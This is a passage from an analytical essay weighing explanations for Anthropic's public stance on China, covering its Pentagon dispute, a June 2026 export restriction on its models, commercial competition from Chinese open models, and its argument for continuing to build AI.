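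The dispute is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic says whatever Washington wants to hear. The company could have kept its contracts by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but in February it refused over two of the tools Amodei had warned about in January. Its warnings about democracies are easier to believe now that it has lost contracts over them. In his message on the first day of trading, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise is weaker evidence than the refusal, because it was easier to make.

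The quarrel also made arguments about China more useful to Anthropic. Officials were calling the company a danger to the country, and China was the subject on which Amodei could most easily show that he was on their side. In a statement that February, he defended himself by citing Anthropic's refusal to serve companies linked to the CCP and its support for chip controls as evidence of its commitment to American security.

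Anthropic published its paper on the CCP three months later, with the designation still in force. The timing may be a coincidence, since Amodei had ranked the CCP first in January, before Trump's order. But it would have been a natural moment for Anthropic to stress the enemy it shared with the administration and leave out their disagreement about domestic surveillance. So Anthropic probably does court Washington in its choice of words and subjects, but it has not been willing to change its main policies to do so.

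### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all countries. Zhou writes that Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. The suspension presumably included Americans because export rules can also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, and a company can't quickly sort its users by nationality. The restrictions ended in late June, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site relaying Politico.

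The episode lasted weeks at most, but Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It had also disclosed failures to comply with export rules and admitted that outsiders had got around its controls.

The order was awkward for Anthropic in two ways. First, the company had spent years arguing that powerful AI is too important to sell freely, and in 2023 Amodei had included trained models in the supply chain he wanted the government to secure. Officials who accepted that argument could reasonably apply it to Claude. Second, in May Anthropic had asked Washington to promote American models abroad so that other countries would not depend on Chinese ones. A month later, the government gave those countries a good reason to want models Washington could not switch off, such as the open-weight models Chinese labs publish.

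The order is weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions than the Pentagon dispute, because the government, not the company, made the decision. It suggests only that any attempt to win goodwill in Washington had not protected the company much. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action".

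### Restrictions that help Anthropic's business

If Anthropic wanted restrictions on China for commercial reasons, it would probably have pressed harder for them as Chinese competition grew, supported those that helped its business and opposed those that hurt it.

A lead over Chinese labs can be valuable to Anthropic. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, Anthropic earns most of its money from models that no Chinese lab can yet match. If the lag fell to three months, customers could find Chinese equivalents for some of those models, probably at a much lower price. Chip controls and action against distillation would both help prevent this.

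Customers were already trying the alternatives. Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, processed 13 percent of its text with open models in April 2026 and more than half in August. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent on the platform, but in September it cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent.

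The same figures weaken this explanation, because most of the shift happened after April. By then Anthropic had been lobbying for chip controls for more than a year, had barred Chinese-owned customers and had put the CCP first among those who might seize power. Anthropic may have anticipated the competition, but in January 2025 most of its competitors for business customers were American. If it had been lobbying only to protect its sales, it would have had little reason to start with China.

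Chip controls also don't help Anthropic against its most important competitors, OpenAI and Google, which benefit from them just as much. OpenAI supported the same three bills in 2026. No American company could ask Congress to cut OpenAI off from chips, so Anthropic might lobby against its Chinese competitors just because they are the rivals it can lobby against. Anthropic also rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which gives it a reason to be polite about both.

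Some of Anthropic's positions cost it money or could have. It gave up Chinese-owned customers, criticized chip sales by Nvidia, one of its investors, and opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. In the prospectus it acknowledged that American chip controls had already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world, and that further changes could alter the price it pays for computing. Commercial interest is a good explanation for how hard Anthropic campaigned against distillation, but a poor one for the origin of its chip policy.

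### A reason to keep building

Anthropic says AI might be catastrophic and builds it anyway, so it needs an answer to anyone who tells it to stop. A convenient answer is that a foreign government will build the technology regardless. If this is why Anthropic talks about China, the argument should appear whenever the company has to justify its work, and become more prominent as its warnings become more severe.

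Amodei first clearly referred to a state rival in his 2023 Senate testimony, where he did so to make this argument. He used the argument again in November 2026 to reject a pause. By then, his warnings about AI had become much more urgent.

But the argument doesn't justify Anthropic in particular, as the message about Gulf money had already shown. To justify itself, the company still relies on its March 2023 claim that there should be a careful developer at the frontier. It could still make that claim, and keep operating, even under a perfect treaty with Beijing.

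In its prospectus, Anthropic gave investors a commercial reason for the company to keep going. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build better ones, which it calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them. thezvi also concluded that Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators on its own but would accept the rest of its slowdown only if the whole industry joined.

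These passages suggest that Anthropic would keep building AI even if China stopped competing. Competition within the United States and the premise of the 2023 essay would be reason enough. Citing China makes the decision easier to defend in public, and some readers may find it the most persuasive part of the case.

Since September 2026 Amodei has also used China to argue for slowing down, saying that a lead over China should be used for months of safety work. He would not need to add this if he were only looking for an excuse to build. He could still be using China for both purposes, since the lead he wants would justify continuing to build as well as caution.

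### Motive and merit

Whether Anthropic is right about China is a separate question. Chip controls could be wise or mistaken regardless of whether they protect Anthropic's profits or Amodei believes what he has written about them. Their merits depend on, among other things, how soon powerful AI arrives, how much a lack of chips holds back Chinese labs, and how fast Huawei can replace Nvidia.

Anthropic's motive matters more when readers have to take its word. Epoch AI and government institutes have measured the gap between American and Chinese models, so nobody needs to trust Anthropic's estimate of it. But when the prospectus says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, the attribution is still the company's own, as Zhou noted. Repeating the claim in a document that carries legal liability makes it more likely that Anthropic believes it, but gives outsiders no new way to check it. Outsiders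 also have to take Anthropic's word for how much Chinese labs gained from distillation. Because Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these claims, it should expect people to ask for its records.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the change. An early belief about authoritarian governments can explain the chip policy, and the approach of powerful AI can explain its growing urgency. The rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot can explain the attention to companies, while Anthropic's new staff and its trouble with the administration can explain some of the wording. A sincere belief can also be profitable, and people tend to examine their beliefs less carefully when they profit from them.

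The explanations are compatible as long as none is treated as complete. If Anthropic's concern about China were only commercial strategy, it should not have appeared in 2023 or persisted in a message to staff about raising money. If it were only flattery of the Trump administration, Anthropic would not have spent two years opposing that administration's chip policy. If it were a belief unaffected by Anthropic's interests or audience, the documents would probably have been more consistent, with the paper for Washington giving the dangers from democratic governments as much prominence as Amodei's essay did.

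Future events could give more evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose Chinese labs fell two years behind and stopped taking customers from Anthropic. If the company's concern is mainly commercial, it should then lose interest in controls, but if Amodei is acting on what he says he believes, he should defend them as the source of the lead. Another test would come if a president wanted close cooperation with Beijing. Anthropic could then gain favour by talking less about the CCP, and continuing to name it would hurt the company more than it did in 2026.
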